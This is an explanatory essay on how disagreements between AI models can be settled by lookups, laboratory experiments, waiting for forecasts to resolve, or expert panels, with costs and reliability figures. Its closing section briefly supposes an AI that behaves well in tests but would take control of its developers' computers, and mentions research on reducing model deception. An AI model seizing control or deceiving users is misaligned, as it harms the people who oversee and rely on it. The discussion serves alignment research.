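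In one of their procedures, the Tribunal, one copy of the model quotes evidence for or against the claim, and another looks for counter-evidence and missing qualifications. A third, the auditor, judges what each quotation shows without knowing which side proposed it. A program checks that the quotations are genuine and derives the verdict, or gives none if no quotation passes the audit.

| Procedure | Correct verdicts out of 300 | Tokens per claim |
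|---|---|---|
| One reading by Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model | 186 | 3,754 |
| Majority vote of five readings by the same model | 196 | 18,678 |
| Tribunal made up of the same model | 164 | 17,244 |
| One reading, which the Tribunal overrides when it reaches a verdict | 195 | About 21,000 |
| One reading by the larger Qwen 3.5 27B | 156 | 3,824 |

Five readings cost five times as much as one and added ten correct verdicts. The Tribunal did worse than a single reading because it reached no verdict on 132 claims, 63 of which the single reading had judged correctly. It was more useful as a second opinion. Letting it override the first reading only when it reached a verdict worked about as well as the vote, although it overturned seven correct verdicts. The larger model did badly mainly because it answered "not enough information" on half the claims.

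These were fairly small models with their reasoning mode switched off, and the leading systems of late 2026 would probably do better. Still, the vote of five was wrong on about a third of the claims, even though the models were given the relevant evidence. The hardest claims were the 45 with conflicting evidence, where a single reading by the 9B model got 7 right and the Tribunal got none.

### When experts check the claims

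The human verdicts that serve as the standard in these tests are also open to dispute. Wilde and colleagues measured how far experts agree on political claims, using a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

D_o is how much the experts actually disagree, and D_e is how much they would disagree if they assigned the same mix of verdicts at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. The experts scored 0.83 on what type of source an answer cited, such as scholarly or journalistic, but only 0.39 on whether a claim was true.

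Suppose two experts each call 20% of claims false. If they chose those claims at random, they would differ on 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of claims. An alpha of 0.39 means that their actual disagreement rate is 61% of that, or about 20%. They agree on the other 80%, which is no more often than either would agree with someone who called every claim true.

Most of the disagreement was about how strictly to judge the claims. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. The experts could know the same facts about what governments had said and still differ on whether those facts justified saying "most states". Under the guidelines, they were to mark a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicted it, but they still had to decide what counted as clear. More senior experts settled their disagreements.

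The automated judge in *NewsBench* was stricter than the experts. A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had rejected and the experts had accepted, and found the rejection correct or defensible in 60% of them. One rejected claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained.

Experts also make plain mistakes when the evidence is long. Huang and colleagues hid claims with known answers among the claims from their research reports. PhD-level specialists, each working alone on topics in their own field, judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Huang and colleagues then ran an AI agent on the same claims. Where its verdict differed from the specialist's, the specialist saw the agent's reasons and decided which case was stronger. After three rounds with increasingly capable agents, the specialists' accuracy was 90.9%.

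The later rounds took much less time than the first because the specialists reviewed only disagreements. They judged 621 claims in the first round and 361, 247 and 182 in the next three, which together took about a third of the total time. Part of the improvement may come from seeing the same claims again. The method can't correct shared errors. The specialist and the agent were both wrong on 11% of the hidden claims, and the specialist's verdict stayed wrong every time.

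### How lookups fail

Some disagreements survive a careful lookup because of the claim itself or the state of the records.

**Changed facts.** If one model names Alice as the head of a company and another names Bob, both may be right for different years. Niwa and colleagues found that the answers to 46% of their questions could change over time, so they attached a date to every verdict. Checking which date each answer refers to takes little effort and can resolve the disagreement.

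Two models may disagree because they cite conflicting sources, such as one Wikipedia article that says a bridge opened in 1887 and another that says 1889. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that at least 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict another fact there. Choosing between sources is easy if one is more recent or more direct. When *CAAFC* (2026) set out those criteria, models almost always preferred the same piece of evidence as the majority of three annotators. If neither source has that advantage, someone has to find the original record, such as a newspaper report of the opening.

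**Vague terms.** Niwa and colleagues' guidelines include the example claim that Japan spends "a large budget" on scholarships for foreign students. A checker can verify that the budget is 22.2 billion yen, but whether that is large depends on what it is compared with. Somebody has to set a threshold first, just as the school had to choose a meaning for "fairest".

Sometimes the available pages don't settle a claim. One claim in the same guidelines says a person was born at 21:03, which the pages neither confirm nor contradict. In Niwa and colleagues' data, 29% of claims ended with a verdict of "not enough information", although the search had found at least one acceptable page for all but two claims. Claims that something never happened are especially hard to check. For example, no page is likely to report that Japan's weather agency did *not* announce extreme heat for April 2024. Niwa and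 colleagues told their annotators to accept such a claim if none of the pages mentioned an announcement, so the verdict depends on that convention.

**Overruled precedents.** In *Betts v. Brady* (1942), the US Supreme Court held that states did not have to provide a lawyer for every poor defendant facing a serious charge. The Court overruled that decision in *Gideon v. Wainwright* (1963). A model that cites *Betts* today has a real source from the highest authority that supports its claim, but the claim is no longer true. *CaseFacts* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2026) therefore uses "overruled" as a third verdict alongside "supported" and "refuted" in a collection of 6,294 legal claims.

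Searching the web doesn't reliably solve this problem. GPT-4o, now an old model, gave the right verdict on 60.0% of Putta and colleagues' 500 test claims from memory and on 57.4% with web search. The 13-claim difference may be chance, but the searches often returned cases that had little to do with the claim. A complete list of overruled cases would help, though it would not include rulings that Congress has overridden with a new law.

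## Disagreements that only an experiment or time can settle

Some questions can't be answered by looking them up, because nobody has made the measurement yet or the event hasn't happened. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026), in *Refereed Learning*, give the example of two models that predict how proteins interact. Checking one prediction can require making the proteins, purifying them and imaging them with an electron microscope, so Canetti et al. look for procedures that need only one such check.

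### What a laboratory test costs

Most laboratory tests are less elaborate. Suppose two models disagree about whether a newly designed protein will bind to a protein on the surface of a virus. Adaptyv, a company that runs an automated laboratory, needs only the design's sequence to test this. It builds DNA that encodes the design, makes the protein using machinery taken from cells, and measures how strongly the protein binds to its target at five concentrations.

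Naughton's *How to Design Antibodies* puts Adaptyv's 2026 price at $119 to $215 per design, plus a few hundred dollars for the target protein. Results take a few weeks. If the target costs $300, settling one disagreement by testing a single design costs up to $515, but testing 50 designs against the same target reduces the target's cost to $6 per design. Twist Bioscience, a competitor, advertises antibodies from $87.75 per variant in five business days. It lists binding measurements separately, with data in as few as eight business days.

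Two laboratories don't always get the same result from the same test. In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, Shanehsazzadeh (2026) had Anthropic's Claude models design proteins to bind 16 targets and sent the designs to two companies for testing. The companies' initial results agreed on 89% of the 1,235 designs that both measured. Most designs didn't bind, so random results in the same proportions would have agreed on about 62%.

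Some of the conflicts arose because the laboratories tested slightly different things. For one protein, Twist attached a second protein that covers part of the target's surface, so a design that binds there could pass at Adaptyv and fail at Twist. Another target clumped together in both laboratories, so the 120 designs against it got no usable result.

### Choosing the experiment

Even an accurate experiment can settle a disagreement between two models only if they predict different results, just as a test can distinguish two programs only in a case where they differ. The basic principle is to run the next experiment where the rival predictions are furthest apart. *GPdoemd* (2018), which describes software for planning such experiments, traces this principle to Hunter and Reiner (1965).

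Suppose models A and B predict how many millimetres a strip of new plastic will stretch before it breaks. At 20°C, A predicts 10 and B predicts 12. At 80°C, A still predicts 10 but B predicts 30. The measurement error has a standard deviation of 5 and follows a bell curve. The tester backs whichever model comes closer to the average of n measurements. If one of the models is right, the chance of picking it is

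$$r = \Phi\left(\frac{\Delta\sqrt{n}}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where Δ is the gap between the predictions, σ is the measurement error, and Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations above its mean.

| Temperature | Gap | Chance of the right verdict from one strip | Strips needed for a 98% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20°C | 2 | 58% | 100 |
| 80°C | 20 | 98% | 1 |

At $50 a strip, settling the same disagreement costs $5,000 at 20°C and $50 at 80°C. Needing fewer runs matters more when each run is slow. *Computing T-optimal designs via nested semi-infinite programming and twofold adaptive discretization* (2022) gives the example of a large chemical reactor, which takes time and energy to reach the right temperature and pressure before an experiment can start.

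Box and Hill (1967) objected that the widest gap isn't always the best place to test, because choosing by gap size alone ignores measurement noise and uncertainty in the predictions. Suppose B's prediction of 30 could easily be off by 20. The combined uncertainty is then √(5² + 20²), or about 21, which is as large as the gap. If the models differ by only 12 at 60°C, but B's prediction there is uncertain by 3, the combined uncertainty is about 6, half the gap, so 60°C is the better place to test.

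Their alternative, as *Active Discrimination Learning for Gaussian Process Models* (2022) explains, was to choose the experiment expected to most reduce uncertainty about which model is right. If A and B are equally likely to be right at the start, that uncertainty is one bit. When both predictions are exact, testing a strip at 20°C removes 0.03 bits on average, and testing one at 80°C removes 0.91.

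All of this assumes that one of the models is right, an assumption that *Optimal experimental design and some related control problems* (2008) states explicitly. If the strip stretches 50 mm at 80°C, B's prediction is closer, but the result is still four standard deviations from it, so both models are probably wrong.

Sometimes no available experiment can distinguish the models. *Design of Experiments for Model Discrimination Hybridising Analytical and Data-Driven Approaches* (2018) describes a rule that ends the search for an experiment when even the largest gap between the models' predictions is too small compared with the noise. A tester then needs a better instrument, but a difference of 2 mm may not be worth settling if the plastic will only be used at 20°C.

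### Tests that can harm the patient

Suppose two models read the same chest scan, and one classifies a spot on the lung as cancer while the other classifies it as a scar. A doctor can take a sample with a needle, and a pathologist can usually give a diagnosis within days. But the needle can collapse the lung. If one biopsy in a hundred leads to $10,000 worth of harm and treatment, that risk adds an average of $100 to the cost of each biopsy, and the patient bears most of it.

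Repeating the scan in three months avoids a needle biopsy. If the spot has grown, cancer is more likely, but waiting has delayed treatment by three months. A biopsy that finds cancer cells is nearly always right, but when it finds none, the needle may have missed the spot.

### Waiting for a forecast to resolve

Settling a forecast usually takes little besides waiting. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of AI forecasters that uses only questions whose answers are unknown when the forecasts are submitted. This prevents forecasters from looking up the answers, but it makes the delay unavoidable. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* puts the wait at about 10 days for a preliminary ranking and 50 days for the main one.

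The wait is different in other tests. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), the average time from forecast to outcome was 38 days. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes a benchmark that cuts the wait to two or three days by using only events due to resolve the next day. Some ForecastBench questions run for ten years.

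Somebody then has to establish what happened. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, found that this took a person with AI help 13 minutes per question on average, or about $11 at $50 an hour. They also automated the work for 1,499 questions, and an expert who checked 100 of the verdicts found four wrong.

Even a correctly recorded outcome may be weak evidence of which forecast was better. Suppose one model puts the chance of an event at 60% and another at 70%, and one of them has the true probability. If we choose the 70% forecast when the event happens and the 60% forecast when it doesn't, we will be right only 55% of the time. Being right 95% of the time takes about 240 independent questions with the same pair of forecasts. If the forecasts are 10% and 90%, a single outcome is enough to choose correctly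 90% of the time.

ForecastBench releases 500 questions every two weeks, according to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026). If one model forecasts 60% and another 70% on a tenth of them, collecting 240 such questions takes five releases, and then the questions have to resolve. More than 240 would be needed because many of the questions concern the same series on different dates and so aren't fully independent.

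Early rankings can therefore change. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, on ForecastBench's preliminary list. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) points out that three of the four had fallen below the superforecasters by April, as more questions resolved. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the comparison. By July, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the main list. That comparison is limited because the superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024.

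### When people dispute the outcome

People may be unable to agree on an outcome even after it has happened. Metaculus, a forecasting platform where people write the questions, has historically annulled about 8% of them. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of their questions should have been annulled. In one of the three cases their expert found, a US government shutdown had stopped collection of the data needed to decide the question.

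The three AI agents that resolved the 1,499 questions disagreed on 131 of them, and a stronger model then broke the tie. Many of the hardest questions depended on whether something had *not* happened. If the United States attacked Greenland, everyone would hear about it, so a lack of news reports settles that question. But few newspapers would report that the Treasury had added five Venezuelan names to a sanctions list, so someone has to search the list itself. To determine whether a list of road-safety grants had appeared by a deadline, one model relied on the current web page, while another looked for archived copies from the period.

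These disagreements are about facts that someone can look up, so settling them takes a lookup as well as the wait. Clear resolution rules prevent some of them, but no rule helps if the agency named in the question stops publishing.

### Testing on the past

Testing forecasters on past events avoids the wait, but the answers can leak. For *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) saved search results while questions were still open, then repeated the searches for 60 questions after the outcomes were known, using the search companies' own filters to exclude pages published too late. One company's filtered results still practically revealed the outcome for 92% of the questions. The filters can fail when a page is updated but keeps its original date, as when a preview of a football match becomes a report of the final score.

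The leak made a model look far better at forecasting than it was. Forecasts are usually measured by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.224 with search results saved at the time, and 0.137 and 0.080 with filtered results from two search companies. If two models disagree about a past event and both can search, the winner may simply be the one that found the answer.

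Saved search results solve this problem, but somebody has to collect them before the event. They are also a fair test only for models that finished training before the outcomes were known.

In science, past data often fail for a different reason. *The Value and Use of Data in Chemical Engineering Practice* (2022) notes that rival models may fit historical data equally well. If every earlier test of the plastic was run at 20°C, even a large archive of results would do little to show whether A or B is right.

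### Simulation and proxy outcomes

A simulation is good for deciding what to test. Claude ranked its protein designs mainly by the scores of structure-prediction models. Shanehsazzadeh compared 41 of these rankings with the laboratory results. Each ranking covered 30 designs, and each target had up to three rankings. Of the designs ranked first, 49% bound their targets, compared with 28% of all designs in the same rankings. Testing only the top five designs in every ranking would have found at least one binder for 13 of the 14 targets that had any. At $150 a test, that would cost $750 per ranking instead of $4,500 for all 30 designs.

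The scores were much less reliable for determining whether a design would bind, or how tightly. Designs for the three least successful targets had median scores of 0.68 to 0.70, barely below the 0.72 for two successful targets, yet none of the 90 designs for one of the three bound. Among the designs that bound, a higher score hardly predicted tighter binding.

Naughton says researchers should probably reject a design if two structure models predict different positions for it on the target. This makes sense for someone who has thousands of other designs and can accept discarding a good one, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know whether this particular design works.

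The laboratory result may be a proxy, an outcome that is quick to measure and stands in for the one that matters. To become a drug, a protein that binds its target must also be stable, have the intended effect in living cells, and be safe and effective in patients. Suppose model A's design binds more tightly than model B's, but also sticks to healthy tissue. A's design will do better in the binding test, and repeating the test will only make the wrong verdict look more certain. Checking for unwanted binding costs $300 to $1,000 for each additional protein, not counting the test itself, and nobody can know in advance which proteins to try.

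ForecastBench's preliminary ranking is a proxy too. It includes only questions generated from data series, such as share prices, where models have an advantage because they can process a lot of data. Questions from prediction markets, which more often concern one-off events, count only in the main ranking. AI systems first matched superforecasters on the data questions.

### Consistency checks and market prices

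One way to test a forecaster immediately is to look for contradictions in its forecasts. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) measures contradictions by the profit a trader could make from them. If a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same election, a trader can sell it a bet on each party for 60 cents, with each bet paying $1 if that party wins. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1.

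Among the models tested, those that contradicted themselves in certain ways also tended to forecast less accurately. The most useful check compares a model's probability that two events both happen with its probability of the first multiplied by its probability of the second given the first. On two sets of questions, this check's correlation with the Brier score, a measure of forecast error, was 0.92 and 0.71. Checking whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100% was much less useful, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. Part of the link may exist only because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

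A forecaster can pass several of these checks by answering 50% to everything. Paleka and colleagues also found that making forecasts more consistent didn't reliably make them more accurate. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reconcile related forecasts using the reasoning behind them, which improved the Brier score by 9%. A language model without this training removed every contradiction but made the score 4% worse.

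Consistency cannot settle a disagreement between two coherent forecasters. If one gives the Democrats a 70% chance of winning and the Republicans 30%, and the other gives the Democrats 40% and the Republicans 60%, neither has contradicted itself.

Where a prediction market exists, it offers a better immediate answer. In Tao and colleagues' test, market prices just before the event scored 0.176, while the four main models scored between 0.217 and 0.244 (lower is better). If two models put an event at 40% and 70% and the market price implies 68%, it makes sense to act on the higher forecast for now. The market can still be wrong, and its price was on the wrong side of 50% for 28% of the questions.

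### Results that arrive too late

Before Norway's central bank announced its interest rate decision in September 2026, all four models in that test lowered their estimates of the chance of a rise, because inflation seemed to be easing. The market moved the other way, and the bank raised the rate. The announcement settled the question almost perfectly and at no cost, but it came too late for a borrower who had to choose between a fixed and a variable mortgage the week before.

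A result that arrives late can still show which model to trust next time, provided that model is still in use. A model that makes a ten-year forecast will probably be out of use by the time the forecast resolves. The same is probably true of models that answered the questions resolving in 2028 that Paleka and colleagues wrote in 2024 to test consistency.

The borrower could instead ask both models to predict something that will be known sooner, such as an inflation figure due before the bank meets. If their predictions are very different, the published figure gives some evidence about which model forecasts the economy better, though a model can be right about inflation and wrong about how the bank will respond.

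## Disagreements that only experts can judge

Some disagreements come down to an expert's opinion, but what that opinion is worth depends on why the question needs an expert.

Experts may agree with one another but be hard to find. Suppose two models read an X-ray of a wrist and only one reports a fracture. If any radiologist would see the break at a glance, one radiologist's opinion reliably settles the disagreement, and most of the cost comes from finding a radiologist and waiting for the answer. Much the same was true of First Proof's referees, who seldom disagreed about research proofs.

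Experts may also disagree even when a right answer exists. If two models disagree about whether a patient's biopsy shows cancer, only one is right, but two pathologists may read the slide differently too. One pathologist's verdict is therefore only evidence of which model is right. A second opinion adds to that evidence, as long as the two pathologists don't tend to make the same mistakes.

Other disagreements have no single right answer. One model may recommend a harsh treatment that adds a few months of life, and another a gentler one that keeps the patient at home. Doctors can explain what each treatment involves, but the choice depends on what the patient values. It therefore matters who has the authority to decide, and there is no reliability r to measure because there is no single correct verdict.

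People often don't know which of these situations they are in. The usual measurement, how often experts agree, doesn't tell them.

### Comparing professional work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) compared AI models with professionals on tasks from 44 occupations. The tasks took a professional seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, experts from the same occupation read the request and its reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison took over an hour, and two experts agreed 71% of the time.

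That figure has two very different explanations. Suppose first that one piece of work is always better and that each expert independently picks it with probability p. Ignoring ties, two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

For a rate of 71%, p is about 82%. On this account, one expert in five or six gets it wrong.

Now suppose that experts never make mistakes. On 42% of the comparisons, one piece is plainly better and everyone picks it. The other 58% are a matter of taste, and each expert is equally likely to prefer either piece. Two experts then agree on the clear 42% and, by chance, on half of the rest, so their agreement rate is also 71%.

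The truth is probably a mixture. The experts considered correctness, style, layout and appearance. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy, so an expert who cares about slide design and one who checks the sums could choose differently without either making a mistake. Some experts may also have recognised the models, since Grok's responses occasionally included its name.

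### The price of an expert's opinion

AI companies buy expert judgements in bulk. *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, by Hornstein and Weinberg, describes a market in which lawyers, doctors and people with PhDs grade models' answers. One supplier is Handshake, whose annualised revenue from AI training has risen from $550 million to nearly $1 billion.

Another supplier, Mercor, says it pays an average of $86 an hour, according to Fortune (2026), which found postings from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts. Mercor's general posting for specialists, *Expert Model Trainer*, offers $50 to $140.

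The table prices a GDPval-style comparison at $86 per expert, for one hour of work. Its last column assumes that a right answer exists and that each expert independently finds it 82% of the time.

| Procedure | Average cost | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | $86 | 82% |
| Two experts, with no verdict if they differ | $172 | 96%, but only 71% of cases get a verdict |
| Two experts, and a third if they differ | $197 | 92% |
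| Three experts | $258 | 92% |

Calling the third expert only when the first two disagree saves $61 without changing the result, because a third vote can't overturn two that agree. Experts earn $50 to $150 an hour, so three opinions would cost $150 to $450 if each took an hour. The actual cost is higher because the comparisons took more than an hour and a client presumably pays Mercor more than the expert receives.

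Patwardhan and colleagues had each model attempt each of the 220 tasks three times, with three graders per attempt. That is 1,980 comparisons per model, or about $170,000 at $86 each.

If the question is one of taste, asking more experts only shows more precisely how opinion divides. Suppose 60% of an occupation prefers one design. A panel of three will favor that design only 65% of the time, and raising this to 95% takes about 65 experts, who cost $5,590. The same numbers apply to a factual question that each expert gets right 60% of the time, but in that case the larger panel's answer is probably true.

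### When physicians disagree

HealthBench, a test of AI models' medical answers, relies on physicians to decide whether an answer meets a criterion, such as asking for missing information. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians. Two physicians usually judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, so random verdicts in the same proportions would have produced disagreement in about 35% of cases.

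Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physician's identity accounted for 2.4% of the variance in verdicts, and the criterion for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% came from the individual case, or from how a particular physician responded to it. Some of that remainder reflects real differences in quality between AI answers, but a rough calculation from the disagreement rate suggests that about 70% of it is disagreement.

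Disagreements between physicians were very hard to predict. A model that used features such as the length of the answer had an AUROC of 0.58, where 0.5 is chance, and one based on the meaning of the text did no better than chance. Excluding seven physicians with unusual grading patterns lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. A buyer therefore can't save much by avoiding such physicians, or by getting second opinions only on cases that look contentious.

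Missing information was a better predictor of disagreement. The odds that physicians disagreed were 2.55 times as high when a question lacked context or was ambiguously worded. If a patient asks about a painkiller without saying whether she is pregnant, one physician may accept an answer that another considers unsafe. Asking her takes far less effort than finding a second physician. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference, perhaps because physicians can agree that the answer is unknown. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

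Borderline cases are especially hard to judge. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists' concordance was 75.3% overall but only 48% for borderline abnormal cells. If models also tend to differ on borderline slides, the pathologists who settle those disagreements will be less reliable on them than they are overall.

### Conflicts that change nothing

Many disagreements between experts have no practical consequence. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026) asked oncologists 500 questions about the records of 100 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer that doctors often treat for years. Some questions, such as whether a patient was taking a certain drug, needed only one document. Others, such as whether the patient qualified for a cell therapy, required combining test results and reports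 from different dates.

Two oncologists reviewed 500 questions separately and gave the same answer to 326 (65.2%). Both declined to answer another 29. A senior haematologist reviewed the remaining 145 and reached an answer on 143.

| What the haematologist found | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent answers in different words | 56 | 39.2% |
| An error or omission that wouldn't change a clinical decision | 52 | 36.4% |
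| A conflict with different consequences for treatment | 12 | 8.4% |
| An ambiguous question or record | 10 | 7.0% |
| Only one oncologist had answered | 8 | 5.6% |
| Correct answers with different amounts of detail | 5 | 3.5% |

The haematologist reviewed about 12 cases for each conflict that mattered to treatment. Checking first whether the answers meant the same thing could have removed many of the 56 equivalent pairs from the review. But recognising the 52 harmless errors takes medical knowledge, so the haematologist would still have had to do much of the work.

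When both oncologists answered, they agreed on 83% of the simplest questions and 61% of the most complex. Most of these questions had answers in the records, so a verdict could be wrong. Moll and colleagues later compared an AI system's answers with the 469 final answers, and the haematologist found 11 cases in which the system was right and the oncologists' final answer was wrong. The same haematologist had drafted the questions and settled all the disagreements, so an independent reviewer might have found more.

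### Correct or important

Experts can accept the same facts and still disagree about what matters. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists assessed 2,960 criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. They judged whether each criticism was correct and, if so, rated its significance on a three-level scale.

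For 27 of the papers, a second scientist rated the same criticisms. The two agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time and on significance 59.9% of the time. Because most of the criticisms were correct, two scientists who assigned ratings at random, in the same proportions, would have agreed on correctness about 80% of the time, compared with about 42% for significance. The higher agreement on correctness therefore doesn't show that facts are easier to agree on than importance.

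Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.28 for correctness and 0.31 for significance, where 1 is perfect agreement. Kim and colleagues prefer a statistic less sensitive to lopsided ratings, which gives 0.82 and 0.44. So whether these scientists agreed more about correctness than about significance depends on how one corrects for chance.

The work took 469 hours, or about 4.3 hours for each scientist's reading of a paper. Each reading covered roughly 35 criticisms, so each criticism took about seven minutes, or $10 at $86 an hour. But someone who wants a verdict on just one criticism may have to pay for most of the reading, which would cost up to $370.

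Official committees have trouble agreeing too. NeurIPS, a large AI conference, had two committees independently review about a tenth of its submissions in 2014 and again in 2021. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

### Can a stronger model stand in?

Patwardhan and colleagues also trained a model to imitate their expert graders. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, only five percentage points less often than they agreed with one another. If each expert is right 82% of the time and errors are independent, the model would be right about 75% of the time. The model is faster and cheaper than the experts, but Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider it a full substitute for them.

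The medical evidence is similar. On HealthBench, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li et al., 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used models as judges. When researchers compared the judges with experts, agreement was often moderate or strong, but reliability varied widely between tasks. A model may favour the first answer it reads, a longer answer, or one from a related model. Many of the studies used older models such as GPT-4o, so newer judges may do better.

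A model can match the experts' agreement rate and still make worse mistakes. Moll and colleagues' AI system made errors on 12.2% of the myeloma questions, while the oncologists had disagreed because of error on 13.6%. But 33 of the system's 57 errors were clinically significant, compared with 12 of the oncologists' 64 disagreements. The system used GPT-OSS-120B, which the hospital could run on its own computers. The strongest models of late 2026 might make fewer serious errors.

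Kim and colleagues' results suggest that a model can be a good individual reviewer but a poor addition to a panel of other models. On average, 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct, highly significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper, although more of GPT-5.2's criticisms were incorrect. But when the researchers paired criticisms from two different AI reviewers, 21% of the pairs made the same point, compared with 3% for two humans, so a second human is more likely to raise new points than a second model. Three AI reviewers together raised only 46% of the humans' criticisms.

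A panel of models may also fail to reach a verdict. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, built a system that breaks an answer into small steps and accepts it only if model judges approve the justification for every step. It accepted 105 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions. Nine of these, including five in mathematics, conflicted with the answer key.

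Four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, then voted twice on each of the nine disputes, once without knowing where the answers came from and once knowing which was the key. A verdict required three votes for the same answer, and Saldivar and Slivinski counted a dispute as settled only if both rounds gave the same verdict. The panel settled two disputes for Theoria and one for the key, and left six ambiguous.

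The six disputes were ambiguous for different reasons. In one, all four models declined in both rounds to choose either answer. In another, they split 2–2 both times. In a third, Theoria's answer won 3–0 when the models didn't know which answer was the key, but lost 2–1 when they did. Two other model graders had earlier considered all nine of Theoria's answers defensible, including the one the panel rejected. These results show that voting by strong models can't always replace human specialists, but they don't show whether specialists would have done better.

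### Contested comments and costly ones

Two models might disagree about whether a newspaper should remove a reader's sarcastic comment. Readers may understand the joke equally well and still disagree about whether it is acceptable. A moderator can decide, and the newspaper can later make that decision a rule, but no hidden fact makes the decision right.

Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, studied such decisions using 142,658 online comments, each with the share of human raters who called it toxic. Yadav treats a human moderator's decision as authoritative on policy, but not necessarily as objective truth. The main analysis assigns a cost of 5 to leaving up a toxic comment, 1 to removing a harmless one, and 0.5 to asking a moderator. If a share p of raters call a comment toxic, the expected cost is 5p for leaving it up and 1 − p for removing it.

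| Raters who call it toxic | Leave it up | Remove it | Ask a moderator |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in twenty | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| One in six | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| One in two | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Asking a moderator saves the most on a comment that one rater in six finds toxic. It saves nothing on the most contested comments, those that divide raters evenly, because removing such a comment costs no more than asking.

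Yadav then tested two ways to choose comments for review, using a model that costs $0.000025 per comment. One method picked comments that the model gave a close to 50% probability of being toxic. The other used six narrower questions, such as whether the comment was a threat or an insult, and picked comments for which the model's answers to several of them were uncertain.

The narrower questions were much better at finding the comments that divided raters, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.46 for the single probability. But the single probability was better at reducing total cost on Yadav's measure. It scored 0.504, while the narrower questions scored 0.542, about the same as choosing at random (0.546).

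The single probability's success was partly luck. The model overestimated toxicity, so when it gave a probability of 50%, only about 24% of raters would have called the comment toxic. That happens to be close to the one-in-six chance at which asking a moderator reduces the expected penalty most. With better calibrated probabilities, it would be safer to calculate the expected penalties directly. The ranking also depends on how heavily mistakes are penalized. The single probability did better in 12 of 15 combinations of penalties, but the narrower questions did better when leaving up a toxic comment was only twice as bad as removing a harmless one.

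The narrower questions didn't help find contested comments in a separate collection about hate speech, where their AUROC was 0.52 (0.5 is chance). Both methods also used a single model, so Yadav's results don't show which comments two different models would disagree about. Still, a newspaper that sends comments to moderators when models disagree should decide whether it wants human judgement on divisive comments or fewer expensive mistakes, since the two goals may require selecting different comments.

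### When the experts can't show who is right

Expert opinion is especially weak evidence where experts rarely find out that they were wrong. Research on AI alignment, which tries to ensure that AI systems pursue the goals people intend, includes questions of this kind. For example, two models might disagree about whether an AI that behaves well in every test would still behave well if it could take control of its developers' computers. Testing this directly would be too dangerous, because it would give the AI a real chance to take control.

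Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) sorts research by how people can evaluate it. Some research aims to improve a number, such as how often a model deceives its users. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes AI agents that looked for ways to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception. Their best method for reducing deception did better than ideas from experienced researchers. A benchmark measured the improvement, so nobody needed a panel to decide which method scored higher.

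Other alignment research resembles biology or physics, where interpreting results takes judgement but new experiments can expose a bad interpretation. Carlsmith reserves the term "conceptual research" for work that experiments and formal proofs can do little to evaluate. Einstein's theory of relativity doesn't qualify, despite its conceptual depth, because people could check its mathematics and test its predictions.

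Carlsmith points out that people disagree about which existing alignment research is good. Anyone who wants AI to match the best human researchers must therefore first ask who the best ones are. A panel of three can produce a verdict for a few hundred dollars, but the people who chose its members may already have favoured one side. Carlsmith proposes first automating the research that experiments and proofs can check, then using the results to help with the rest.

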